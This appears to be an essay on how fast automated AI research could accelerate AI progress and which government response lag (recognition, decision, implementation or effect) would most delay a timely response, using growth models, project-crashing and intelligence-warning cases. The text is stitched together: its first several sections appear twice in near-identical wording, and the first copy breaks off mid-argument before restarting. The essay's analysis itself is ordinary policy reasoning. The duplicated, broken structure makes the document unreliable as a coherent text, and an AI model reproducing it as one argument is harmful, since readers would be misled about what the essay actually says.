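# Which delay would most hold back governments if automated AI research speeds up AI progress

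## The four response lags and the window they must fit into

AI research automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. The frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, already leave most of their programming to those models and are trying to hand over the rest of the research too. If this greatly speeds up AI progress, governments may want to slow the work down, attach conditions to it, or prepare for its results. Any of these responses takes time, and the delay has several parts. Which part would contribute most to a response coming too late?

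In a hypothetical case, a developer's models start to run most of the company's experiments in January, and its next model is ready in half the usual time. Outsiders can't see this. By August, after a run of surprising releases, the ministers in charge accept that AI progress has sped up. They argue about what to do until February, when the government issues an order that limits how fast the developer may scale up its automated research. An agency then has to write rules, hire inspectors and get them into the building, and enforcement starts in November. The models the developer trained in the meantime are still running, so the danger doesn't begin to fall until April.

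In this made-up timeline, the whole response lag lasts 27 months, from the first January to the last April. It consists of a recognition lag (January to August), a decision lag (August to February), an implementation lag (February to November) and an effect lag (November to April). No government has yet gone through such a sequence from end to end, so any ranking of the four lags is an inference from partial cases.

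### Where the scheme comes from

Economists developed this way of dividing up delay for booms and slumps. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, Milton Friedman (1948) objected to active control of these cycles partly because it comes late. He separated the time it takes to recognise a need for action, the time it takes to act, and the time the action takes to have an effect. According to a Lumen Learning textbook chapter, *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective*, several months may pass before anyone realises that the economy has a problem, and demand may take a year or more to respond after the central bank acts.

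Economists call the time a government needs to recognise a problem, decide what to do and act the "inside lag", and the wait for results the "outside lag". The inside lag tends to be longer for taxes and spending than for interest rates, because a central bank watches the economy full time while a legislature deliberates slowly and has many other issues to deal with. AI policy that needs a new law faces the same legislative delay. With an outside lag of twenty months, a government has to choose a measure for the conditions it expects in twenty months, and forecasts that far ahead are poor.

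### Where one lag stops and the next begins

The boundaries need some care, because it is easy to count the same delay twice.

The recognition lag ends when officials with the power to act accept that the acceleration is happening. A newspaper story or a worried analyst in a government testing institute is not enough. If a minister dismisses a developer's figures as marketing, the government is still in the recognition lag, but if she accepts them and argues that slowing down would give a rival country the lead, it is in the decision lag. Outsiders may not be able to tell the two apart.

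The decision lag ends at adoption, when a head of state signs a law, an agency issues an order, or two countries conclude an agreement. If a legislature passes a reporting law in June that applies from the following June, those twelve months belong to the implementation lag, as does the time the regulator spends on hiring or on a developer's court challenge. The implementation lag includes only time after adoption, so a government can shorten it by doing some of this work early, for instance by hiring inspectors while the legislature is still debating.

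The effect lag begins once the measure is in force and being enforced. The time an inspector spends waiting for access to a data centre is part of the implementation lag. If she has stopped a training run there, but copies of last month's model are still doing research on other machines, the remaining delay is effect lag.

### How a software-driven intelligence explosion would work

All four lags have to fit into the response window, the time from the start of an acceleration until government action can no longer change the outcome much. The window's length depends on the speed of the acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed recent attempt to estimate this. It has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that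 are automating their research.

They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They concentrate on a software-driven one, which would come from better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips. Chips improve slowly because improving them requires building factories, whereas a better model can be used to develop its successor almost at once.

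The loop starts when AI systems can do the work of expert AI researchers. Full automation has not arrived. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's plain-language summary of the paper, cites Anthropic's figure that 26% of its AI research was done with only high-level supervision in August 2026. Once full automation arrives, a developer can run many copies of an AI researcher, and Chan and colleagues estimate how many. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared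 with the thousands of people who do this work at frontier developers today. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as current systems do.

This workforce then looks for improvements. Some let the same model run on less computing power, so the developer can run more copies. Others produce a more capable model, so each copy does better work. Both increase the effective workforce, which then finds the next improvements, and the loop repeats.

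Feedback loops of this kind are common in technology. Better chips run better chip-design software, for example, and that has not caused explosive progress. According to Chan and colleagues, this loop may be different because machines would do more of the work in it. As AI systems take over more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the process. With full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would enlarge the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

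### Returns to research effort

A larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because ideas also get harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on a number that Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, or r.

To define it they need a measure of software quality, A, and a measure of effective research labour, E. Their growth equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ (lambda) measures how much more research gets done when the workforce grows, and β (beta) how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. Under full automation, E is proportional to A because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β), and r is the ratio λ/β.

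If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce. Each doubling of software quality then takes longer than the one before, so progress fades even though machines do all the research. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the pace stays the same. Above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. This can't continue forever, because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how far off they are.

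Chan and colleagues take their values from an earlier analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. The 90% credible intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields r could be below 1, in which case the feedback loop would fizzle out.

The inputs to these estimates are also rough, and a single figure for r doesn't show much of that uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill counted research labour by the number of people who had published papers in a field, which may miss neighbouring fields that also drove progress. Their data also come from years when computing power grew very quickly, so some apparent software progress may have come from more chips, which would make r look too high. But most estimates of r leave out the large improvements made after a model's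 initial training, which would make r look too low.

### From r to seventeen months

The paper's best-known estimate is that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The derivation takes only a few lines.

Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. For the first doubling Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software improvements currently double the efficiency of training. A tenfold growth rate needs log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. They round up to nine and add up the series:

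4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The speed-up arrives unevenly, as some of the nine doublings show.

| Doubling | How long it takes (months) | Time since full automation (months) | Pace at the end (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 |
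| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 |

After ten months, the pace of AI progress has only about doubled. Most of the speed-up happens in the last three or four months, so a government that waits for an unmistakable change would have used most of its time to respond.

I would not treat the 17 months, or any figure like it, as precise.

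## The four response lags and the window they must fit into

AI research automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, already use those models for most of their programming and are trying to automate the rest of their research. If this greatly speeds up AI progress, governments may want to slow the work, attach conditions to it, or prepare for its results. Each of these responses takes time, and the delay has several parts. Which part would contribute most to a response coming too late?

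Suppose that in January a developer's models start to run most of the company's experiments, and its next model is ready in half the usual time. Outsiders can't see this. By August, after a run of surprising releases, the ministers in charge accept that AI progress has sped up. They argue about what to do until February, when the government issues an order limiting how fast the developer may scale up its automated research. An agency then has to write rules, hire inspectors and send them in, so enforcement starts in November. The danger doesn't begin to fall until April, because the models the developer trained in the meantime are still running.

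The response lag is the 27 months from the first January to the last April. It consists of a recognition lag (January to August), a decision lag (August to February), an implementation lag (February to November) and an effect lag (November to April). The dates are made up, and no government has yet gone through all of such a sequence, so any ranking of the four lags is an inference from partial cases.

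### Where the scheme comes from

Economists developed this way of dividing delay for booms and slumps. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, Milton Friedman (1948) observed that economists had concentrated on cyclical movements and how to control them since the Great Depression. He objected to active control partly because it comes late, and he divided the delay into the time it takes to recognise a need for action, the time it takes to act, and the time the action takes to have an effect. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective* says that several months may pass before anyone realises the economy has a problem, and that demand may take a year or more to respond after the central bank acts.

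Economists call the time a government needs to recognise a problem, decide what to do and act the "inside lag", and the wait for results the "outside lag". The inside lag tends to be longer for taxes and spending than for interest rates, because a central bank watches the economy full time, while a legislature deliberates slowly and has many other issues to deal with. AI policy that needs a new law faces the same delays in the legislature. With an outside lag of twenty months, a government has to choose a measure for the conditions it expects twenty months later, and forecasts that far ahead are poor.

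### Where one lag stops and the next begins

The boundaries need some care, because it is easy to count the same delay twice.

The recognition lag ends when officials with the power to act accept that the acceleration is happening. A newspaper story or a worried analyst in a government testing institute is not enough. If a minister dismisses a developer's figures as marketing, the recognition lag is still running. If she believes the figures but says that slowing down would hand the lead to a rival country, the government has moved on to the decision lag, though both responses may look like stalling to outsiders.

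The decision lag ends when a measure is adopted, such as when a head of state signs a law, an agency issues an order, or two countries conclude an agreement. If a legislature passes a reporting law in June that applies from the following June, those twelve months belong to the implementation lag, as does the time the regulator spends on hiring or on a developer's court challenge. The implementation lag includes only the work that remains after adoption, so it is shorter when a government does some of that work early, for instance by hiring inspectors while the legislature is still debating.

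The effect lag begins once the measure is in force and someone is enforcing it. The time an inspector spends waiting for access to a data centre is still part of the implementation lag. If she has stopped a training run but copies of last month's model are still doing research on other machines, the remaining delay is effect lag.

### How a software-driven intelligence explosion would work

All four lags have to fit into the response window, the time from the start of an acceleration until government action can no longer change the outcome much. The window's length depends on how fast the acceleration goes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed recent attempt to estimate that speed. Its more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and people at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies automating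 their research.

They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on a software-driven one, which would come from better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips. Chips improve slowly because somebody has to build factories, while developers can use a better model to work on its successor almost immediately.

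The loop starts when AI systems can do the work of expert AI researchers. Full automation has not arrived. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a plain-language summary of the paper, gives Anthropic's own figure of 26% of its AI research done with only high-level supervision in August 2026. Once AI research is fully automated, a developer can copy its AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. Thousands of people do this work at frontier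 developers today. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as current systems do.

This workforce then looks for improvements. Some let the same model run on less computing power, so the developer can run more copies. Others produce a more capable model, so each copy does better work. Either way, the effective workforce grows and finds further improvements, which enlarge it again.

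Feedback loops of this kind are common in technology. Better chips run better chip-design software, for example, without causing explosive growth. This loop may be different, according to Chan and colleagues, because machines would do more of the work in it. As AI systems take over a growing share of research tasks, each software advance speeds up more of the whole process. With full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would enlarge the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

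### Returns to research effort

A larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on what Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, or r.

To define it they need a measure of software quality, A, and a measure of effective research labour, E. Their growth equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ (lambda) measures how much more research gets done when the workforce grows, and β (beta) measures how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better. Under full automation, E is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and r is the ratio λ/β.

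If r is below 1, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the growing workforce, so each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last, even though machines do all the research. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the pace stays the same. While r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. This can't continue forever, because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how far off those limits are.

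Chan and colleagues take their values from an earlier analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. The 90% credible intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, so the loop could fizzle out in those subfields.

The inputs are also rough. Ho and Whitfill counted research labour by the number of people who had published papers in a field, which may miss neighbouring fields that also drove progress. Their data come from years when computing power grew very quickly, so some of the apparent software progress may have come from more chips, which would make r look too high. Most estimates of r also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make r look too low.

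### From r to seventeen months

The paper's most important result for governments is that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, which takes only a few lines to derive.

Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. For the first doubling Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software improvements currently double the efficiency of training. A tenfold growth rate needs log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. They round up to nine and add up the series:

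4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. The speed-up arrives unevenly over the nine doublings.

| Doubling | How long it takes (months) | Time since full automation (months) | Pace at the end (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 |
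| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 |

After ten months, the pace has only about doubled. Most of the speed-up happens in the last three or four months, so a government that waits for an unmistakable change would already have used most of the time.

The 17 months are shaky as a point estimate. An average λ of 1.40 is odd, for a start, because it means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the research. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and the economists Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, all cap λ at 1, since researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. Capping it while keeping r the same stretches the 17 months to about 23. The spread in r matters more. With β set to 1, the same sum gives about 9 months for an r of 1.9 and about 31 months for an r of 1.2. (Chan and colleagues do not run these variants;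 they are arithmetic on the paper's formula.)

The calculation also assumes that progress starts at today's pace, with no immediate jump when research switches from thousands of humans to millions of automated researchers. Such a jump would make progress reach the tenfold pace sooner, while limits on computing power and data, which the calculation ignores, would make it reach that pace later.

### What could slow the loop down

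Chan and colleagues name four frictions: diminishing returns (already included in r), shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time.

The most direct evidence is on computing power ("compute"), and it is mixed. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If they can make do with fewer or smaller experiments, adding many automated researchers will speed up progress. Otherwise, the automated researchers will have to wait for the same machines. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this by estimating the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if labour can stand in for compute and below 1 if research needs both. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages.

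Their baseline model gave 2.58, which favors an explosion. Their other model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can afford at close to the scale of its largest models. Each experiment gets more expensive as those models grow. This version gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require improvements to get easier to find as software advances, in which case human researchers could set one off without any help.

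So the same 27 data points support opposite conclusions, and the data are not very good. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, because that was the reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the experiments model in particular could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Knowing how well small experiments predict what works at large scale would help settle the question. Some of this extrapolation already works, and automated researchers might get better at it, but nobody has shown how far it extends.

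Data may limit some fields much more than others. In mathematics and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed, and much of AI research has the same quick feedback. Biology often lacks it, so an intelligence explosion could leave AI systems far ahead in some domains while the need for laboratory results slows their progress in others.

There is less evidence about tasks that are hard to automate. If research needs every one of its tasks, the few that only humans can do limit its speed, however fast the rest become. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which better technology gets more research out of each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The outcome depends partly on how quickly that share shrinks. The model deliberately leaves out bottlenecks from training and experimental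 compute, so it can't resolve the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two results. Chan and colleagues cite other theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the limit set by human-only tasks, but they concede that no one has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

That leaves the slow processes, especially training runs, which can take three months or more. The third doubling in the table above already takes less time than that, so later gains must either come from changes that need no new training run or come several doublings per run. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, examined long training runs and costly experiments and concluded that workarounds are possible for both. One is to keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, though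 it is unclear how much progress this would allow.

Ord thinks this friction changes the shape of the whole curve. He calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, which can be seconds for the software tools around a model, months for a better way of training one, and decades for a new way of making chips. He proves that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, capability can't become infinite at a finite date, no matter how much each round adds. The formula behind the 17 months does reach infinite software quality, after just under 19 months, if the series is continued forever. Chan and colleagues also say that such models break down in the limit. Ord finds a different path plausible, in which growth speeds up while automation shortens each generation, settles into a much faster but steady exponential when the generation time stops falling, and eventually levels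 off.

Ord points out that even without runaway growth, research running at a constant ten times its current speed would fit a decade of progress at today's pace into each year.

### How long the window might be

These works estimate the speed of AI progress, but not the response window. Estimating the window also requires a judgment about when government action stops mattering much. One rough marker is the point when progress reaches ten times today's pace, because each year of delay after that allows as much AI progress as a decade at today's pace.

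On that marker, and with no bottleneck beyond diminishing returns, the window closes between nine months and two and a half years after full automation. The calculation by Chan and colleagues falls within that range. If the invented government at the start had begun its 27-month response on the day of full automation, it would have finished in time for the slow end of the range but ten months late for the 17-month case. The window opens before full automation, though, because progress can speed up while people still do part of the research. This earlier period could add a few months to several years, and it is the part of the window that governments can use most easily.

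More than one emergency can also fall within the same window. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, considers a scenario in which a century of technological progress happens in a few years and problems such as new weapons and new forms of autocracy arrive in quick succession. A government would then have to go through all four lags several times.

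Governments would have the most time if no explosion happens. If Whitfill and Wu's less favourable result is right, progress will depend on how fast companies can add chips, and governments will probably have many years. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2026, Ord said that AI systems improving their successors probably won't cause an explosion, and that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away. In a decade, even a slow government can make a mistake, notice it and try again. The differences between the four lags matter most when the window is one to three years, because a government then gets only one attempt.

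## What it means for one lag to bind hardest

A government with only one attempt needs that attempt to take effect before the response window closes. Write R, D, I and E for the lengths of the recognition, decision, implementation and effect lags in months, and W for the length of the window. If each stage starts when the one before it ends, the response arrives R + D + I + E months after the acceleration began, and it succeeds only if

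R + D + I + E ≤ W

The binding lag is the one whose shortening would do most to make this true.

A government somewhat faster than the one with the 27-month response might have R = 4, D = 9, I = 6 and E = 2, or 21 months in all. (The numbers here and in the other invented cases below are illustrative.) If the window lasts 24 months, the response arrives in time. If it lasts 12 months, the government has to save nine months, and only the decision lag is that long. Removing that lag brings the response forward to month 12, just in time. Removing only the implementation lag brings it forward to month 15, only the recognition lag to month 17, and only the effect lag to month 19.

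With a six-month window, removing the decision lag still leaves the response six months late. To respond in time, the government would have to remove either the decision and implementation lags, the only pair that adds up to 15 months, or all three lags other than implementation. The shorter the window, the less the question has a single answer, which is awkward because a government with a short window most needs to know where to start.

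### Why the longest lag need not be the binding one

The decision lag stands out in the 12-month case because the example lets the government remove an entire lag. Real governments save a few weeks at one stage or another. If each stage starts only when the previous one ends, saving a week brings the response forward by one week, whether it comes from the two-month effect lag or the nine-month decision lag. The length of a lag only limits how many weeks can be cut from it.

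Development economists have dealt with a similar confusion between the size of an obstacle and its importance. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, asked which reforms a government should attempt first when its economy has many distortions and it lacks the political capital to fix them all. They write τⱼ for the size of the distortion in activity j (a tax, say), u for the welfare of the average person, and λⱼ for the direct gain in welfare from making that distortion slightly smaller. The full effect is

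du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ × ∂gapᵢ/∂τⱼ

where gapᵢ is the difference between what activity i is worth to society and what it is worth to private agents. The sum covers side effects on other distorted activities, which can add to the gain or wipe it out.

A large τ can come with a tiny λ. If a country has very high taxes on international borrowing but nobody wants to invest there, abolishing the taxes may hardly affect growth. Hausmann and colleagues therefore advise reformers to look for the biggest λ, which they call the most binding constraint, rather than start with the biggest distortion.

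The length of a lag corresponds to τ. In a strict sequence, though, every lag has the same λ, because each week saved brings the response one week earlier. We therefore can't rank the lags by the benefit of saving a week, but we can rank them by what it takes to save one and by the side effects on the other lags. Hausmann and colleagues mostly set side effects aside, because they are nearly impossible to work out in advance across a whole economy. Side effects are easier to track among four lags.

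### What acceleration changes

Acceleration seems to break the tie, because a month near the end of the response contains far more AI progress than a month near the start. Suppose that the pace of progress grows exponentially from today's level to ten times that level over 18 months, and then keeps growing at the same rate. After t months the pace is 10^(t/18) times today's. Integrating this from month a to month b gives the progress in between, in months of progress at today's pace:

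7.8 × (10^(b/18) − 10^(a/18))

This calculation uses the exponential instead of the 17-month path from Chan and colleagues because that path goes to infinity before month 21.

| Lag | Length (months) | Progress during the lag | Same, with recognition a month shorter | Same, with effect a month shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Decision | 9 | 28 | 25 | 28 |
| Implementation | 6 | 48 | 42 | 48 |
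| Effect | 2 | 26 | 23 | 12 |
| Total | 21 | 107 | 93 | 93 |

(Because of rounding, the fourth column seems to add up to 94.)

The progress made in the 21 months would take almost nine years at today's pace. Four years' worth of it occurs during the implementation lag, and nearly as much occurs during the two-month effect lag as during the nine-month decision lag. On these figures, the later lags seem to be the problem and the recognition lag harmless.

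That is wrong. The last two columns show that cutting a month from either the recognition lag or the effect lag saves about 14 months of progress. When the cut is to the recognition lag, less than two of those months come from that lag itself. The rest come from the other three lags, which all start a month earlier, when progress is slower. Either way, the response arrives in month 20, so the month removed is the last one, when progress is fastest. Saving a week in either lag removes the final week, which alone contains about 14 weeks of progress at today's pace.

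Whether or not AI progress is exponential, the amount that happens before a government's response takes effect depends only on the total of the four lags. Acceleration makes each week saved more valuable, by the same amount whichever lag is shortened.

### What does separate the lags

The ranking therefore has to depend on other differences between the stages: what it takes to save a week, whether officials can do the work before any warning, how likely a stage is never to finish, and whether waiting makes later stages harder.

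Project managers face the cost question whenever a job runs late. *A Network Flow Computation for Project Cost Curves* solves the problem of meeting a project deadline at the lowest total cost. Each job has a normal completion time and a shorter "crash" time, and its cost varies linearly between the two. When the jobs must be done one after another, the manager shortens the job that is cheapest to speed up per day saved until it reaches its crash time, then moves to the next cheapest.

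Suppose the window is 16 months, so the government has to save five. It can cut up to two months from recognition at 1 unit of effort per month, up to four from implementation at 2 units, and up to three from the decision at 5 units. It can't shorten the effect lag. The plan that takes the least effort cuts two months from recognition and three from implementation, for a total of 8 units. The government is right to leave the decision lag at nine months, even though it is by far the longest, because each month cut from it would take more effort.

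In practice, the hard part is comparing what it takes to shorten each lag. A government can pay for monitoring and inspectors, but to decide faster it may have to lose a coalition partner or skip a consultation, and there is no agreed way to weigh these against money.

Work that officials finish before the acceleration starts doesn't use up any of the window, however long it takes. Chan and colleagues make this point about legal, institutional and physical safeguards, which can take years to establish and would come too late if governments started on them after the dangerous capabilities arrived. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the US think tank IFP lists such early work, including guidelines that link a level of capability or risk to a response, more staff for the government's AI evaluators, and technology for checking that companies and countries keep to an agreement.

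The stages differ a lot in how much governments can do in advance. An agency can hire staff years early. It can also build instruments for detecting an acceleration, but it can't detect one until it begins. A legislature can debate part of its response in advance, though it may reopen the debate once the acceleration begins.

A government that prepares in advance pays for it even if AI progress never accelerates. Let p be the chance of an acceleration, C the cost of saving a month in advance, and K the cost of saving the same month during the emergency. Preparing is cheaper on average only if C < pK. If p is 20%, saving the month in advance has to cost less than a fifth of what it would cost in the emergency. IFP reduces this problem by favouring measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks turn out to be unlikely. For some months K is practically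 infinite, because a government can't produce an experienced inspector overnight, however much it spends.

So far every stage has eventually ended. Real ones may not: a bill can die in committee, or a court can strike down an order. Compare two governments that each have a 24-month window and 12 months of other lags. The slow one always needs nine months to decide. The erratic one decides in three months half the time and otherwise never decides. The erratic government looks three times as fast in any record of completed decisions, but it fails half the time, and the slow government never does. (With an 18-month window, the slow government would always be late and the erratic one would be the better bet.)

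Data on how long governments take to decide can hide proposals that never become law. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), for example, gives 445 days from proposal to enactment for a US law on AI training for the federal acquisition workforce, but there is no such figure for a proposal that is never enacted.

If stages can fail, the chance of success is the chance that all four finish, multiplied by the chance that they finish within W given that they all finish. Suppose the stages have a 90%, 50%, 80% and 90% chance of finishing, each assuming the earlier stages finished. The chance that all four finish is then about 32%. Raising the decision stage from 50% to 60% brings this to 39%, while raising the effect stage from 90% to 100% brings it only to 36%. An increase of ten percentage points helps most at the stage most likely to fail, even if that stage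 is short.

Intelligence scholars have argued for decades about which stage of delay binds hardest. The case studies described in the CIA's *Review Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025) distinguish failures to detect and communicate a threat from policymakers' failures to act on a warning. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts examined cases including Pearl Harbor and the Korean War and blamed political leaders' disbelief, not a lack of warnings. Disbelief counts as recognition lag, so recognition took too long in these cases, though more intelligence might not have ended the delay. This is consistent with the view in George and Holl's *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997) that preventive action has no chance without early warning, because a necessary warning can still fail to convince anyone.

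Waiting can also make the later stages harder, as it did in the United Kingdom in March 2020. The country's public inquiry into the pandemic cited modelling in which a lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave (The Week, *UK’s COVID lockdown delay led to 23 000 excess deaths inquiry concludes*, 2025). Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson of Oxford dispute the figure and accused the inquiry of treating speculative modelling as historical fact (GB News, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*).

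More importantly here, the inquiry also concluded that the lack of urgency and the rise in infections had "made a mandatory lockdown inevitable". If so, the delay removed milder options and left the government with one that was harder to adopt and enforce. Ireland (2025), in *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, adds that governments had failed to appreciate the scale of the threat in early 2020, so the problem began with recognising the threat.

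AI rules can go out of date while officials are still writing them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Developers can now also improve a model's abilities by using more compute when it runs, so the threshold may miss systems it was meant to catch. A government that spends two years writing such a rule may have to start again.

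On this test, a delay in recognition does the most damage, because three stages come after it, and a delay in the effect lag does the least. Waiting also brings better evidence, which partly offsets the damage. *The Moral Check* (2026) applies an older idea, the Collingridge dilemma, to AI. The dilemma is that people can change a technology's course early on, when they can't yet foresee its effects, but by the time those effects are widespread, changing course has become too expensive.

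### When the stages overlap or affect each other

The answer changes again if the stages can overlap. Suppose four of the six months of implementation go into hiring and training, which need no new law. If the agency starts hiring and training as soon as ministers accept that AI progress has sped up, this work happens during the nine-month debate. Only two months of work then remain after adoption, so the response arrives in month 17 instead of month 21.

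From then on, faster hiring saves no time, because the debate takes longer. Shortening the debate saves time until it is down to four months, at which point the response arrives in month 12. If ministers shorten it further, the law will pass before the inspectors are trained.

Monash University's *Crashing*, a teaching page on project planning, works through a larger case of the same kind. Shortening one activity by one unit of time cuts the project from 14 units to 13. Three chains of activities then tie for the longest, and shortening any single activity no longer helps. To reach 11, the planner has to shorten two activities by two units each. The project can't get any shorter after that, because one of the longest chains contains no activity the planner can shorten. Similarly, a government that overlaps its stages may have a different binding lag after every improvement, and sometimes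 it will have to shorten two lags together to reduce the total delay.

The quality of the evidence affects both the recognition lag and the decision lag. In the original example, officials accept the acceleration in month 4 and adopt a measure in month 13. Suppose they instead accept it in month 2, on thin evidence, and then argue for 13 months because each side can interpret the figures its own way. They would adopt the measure in month 15, two months later than before. With better instruments, they might have solid evidence in month 4, argue for six months and adopt the measure in month 10. A government may therefore gain no time by lowering its standard of proof, but it can shorten the decision lag by measuring better.

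Research on warnings about war gives this some support. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded* presents work by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, who dispute the tendency to blame leaders for being unreceptive or unwilling. They set out to test whether the literature overrates the warnings and underrates how hard it is for leaders to know whom to believe.

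But some leaders don't want to act, and they have little reason to look for evidence that would force them to, so their unwillingness can delay recognition too. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites three cases from Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy P. Burkett: the Korean War, the Tet Offensive and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. US intelligence produced unambiguous warnings of all three, but presidents and defence leaders did not widely recognise them, because they were pursuing other and sometimes contradictory policies. Timing the stages would have shown a long recognition lag, even though the leaders' existing aims caused it. If a government doesn't measure automated AI research because it wants AI companies to move fast, better measurements from outside may not make it respond any sooner.

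Missing tools can similarly delay a decision. IFP expects that companies or countries that want to cooperate on automated research will need stronger ways to trust each other to comply, since whoever breaks the agreement stands to gain. Without such tools, negotiators can stall for months over what looks like a political disagreement but is partly a technical problem that engineers could solve.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI in robots and other machines, also treats delays in observing, institutional response and sharing out the gains and losses as mutually reinforcing. It proposes tracking reporting latency and institutional response time as separate indicators. This would help show which stages take the most time, but timing the stages isn't enough to find the cause of a delay, as the three warning cases show.

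### What the model leaves out

The window probably closes gradually. In the model, a response in month 12 succeeds and one in month 13 fails, but the pandemic had no such cutoff, and each week of delay made things worse. If AI risk builds up in the same way, a late response is still worth having, and the months of progress in the table above are more informative than a simple comparison with W.

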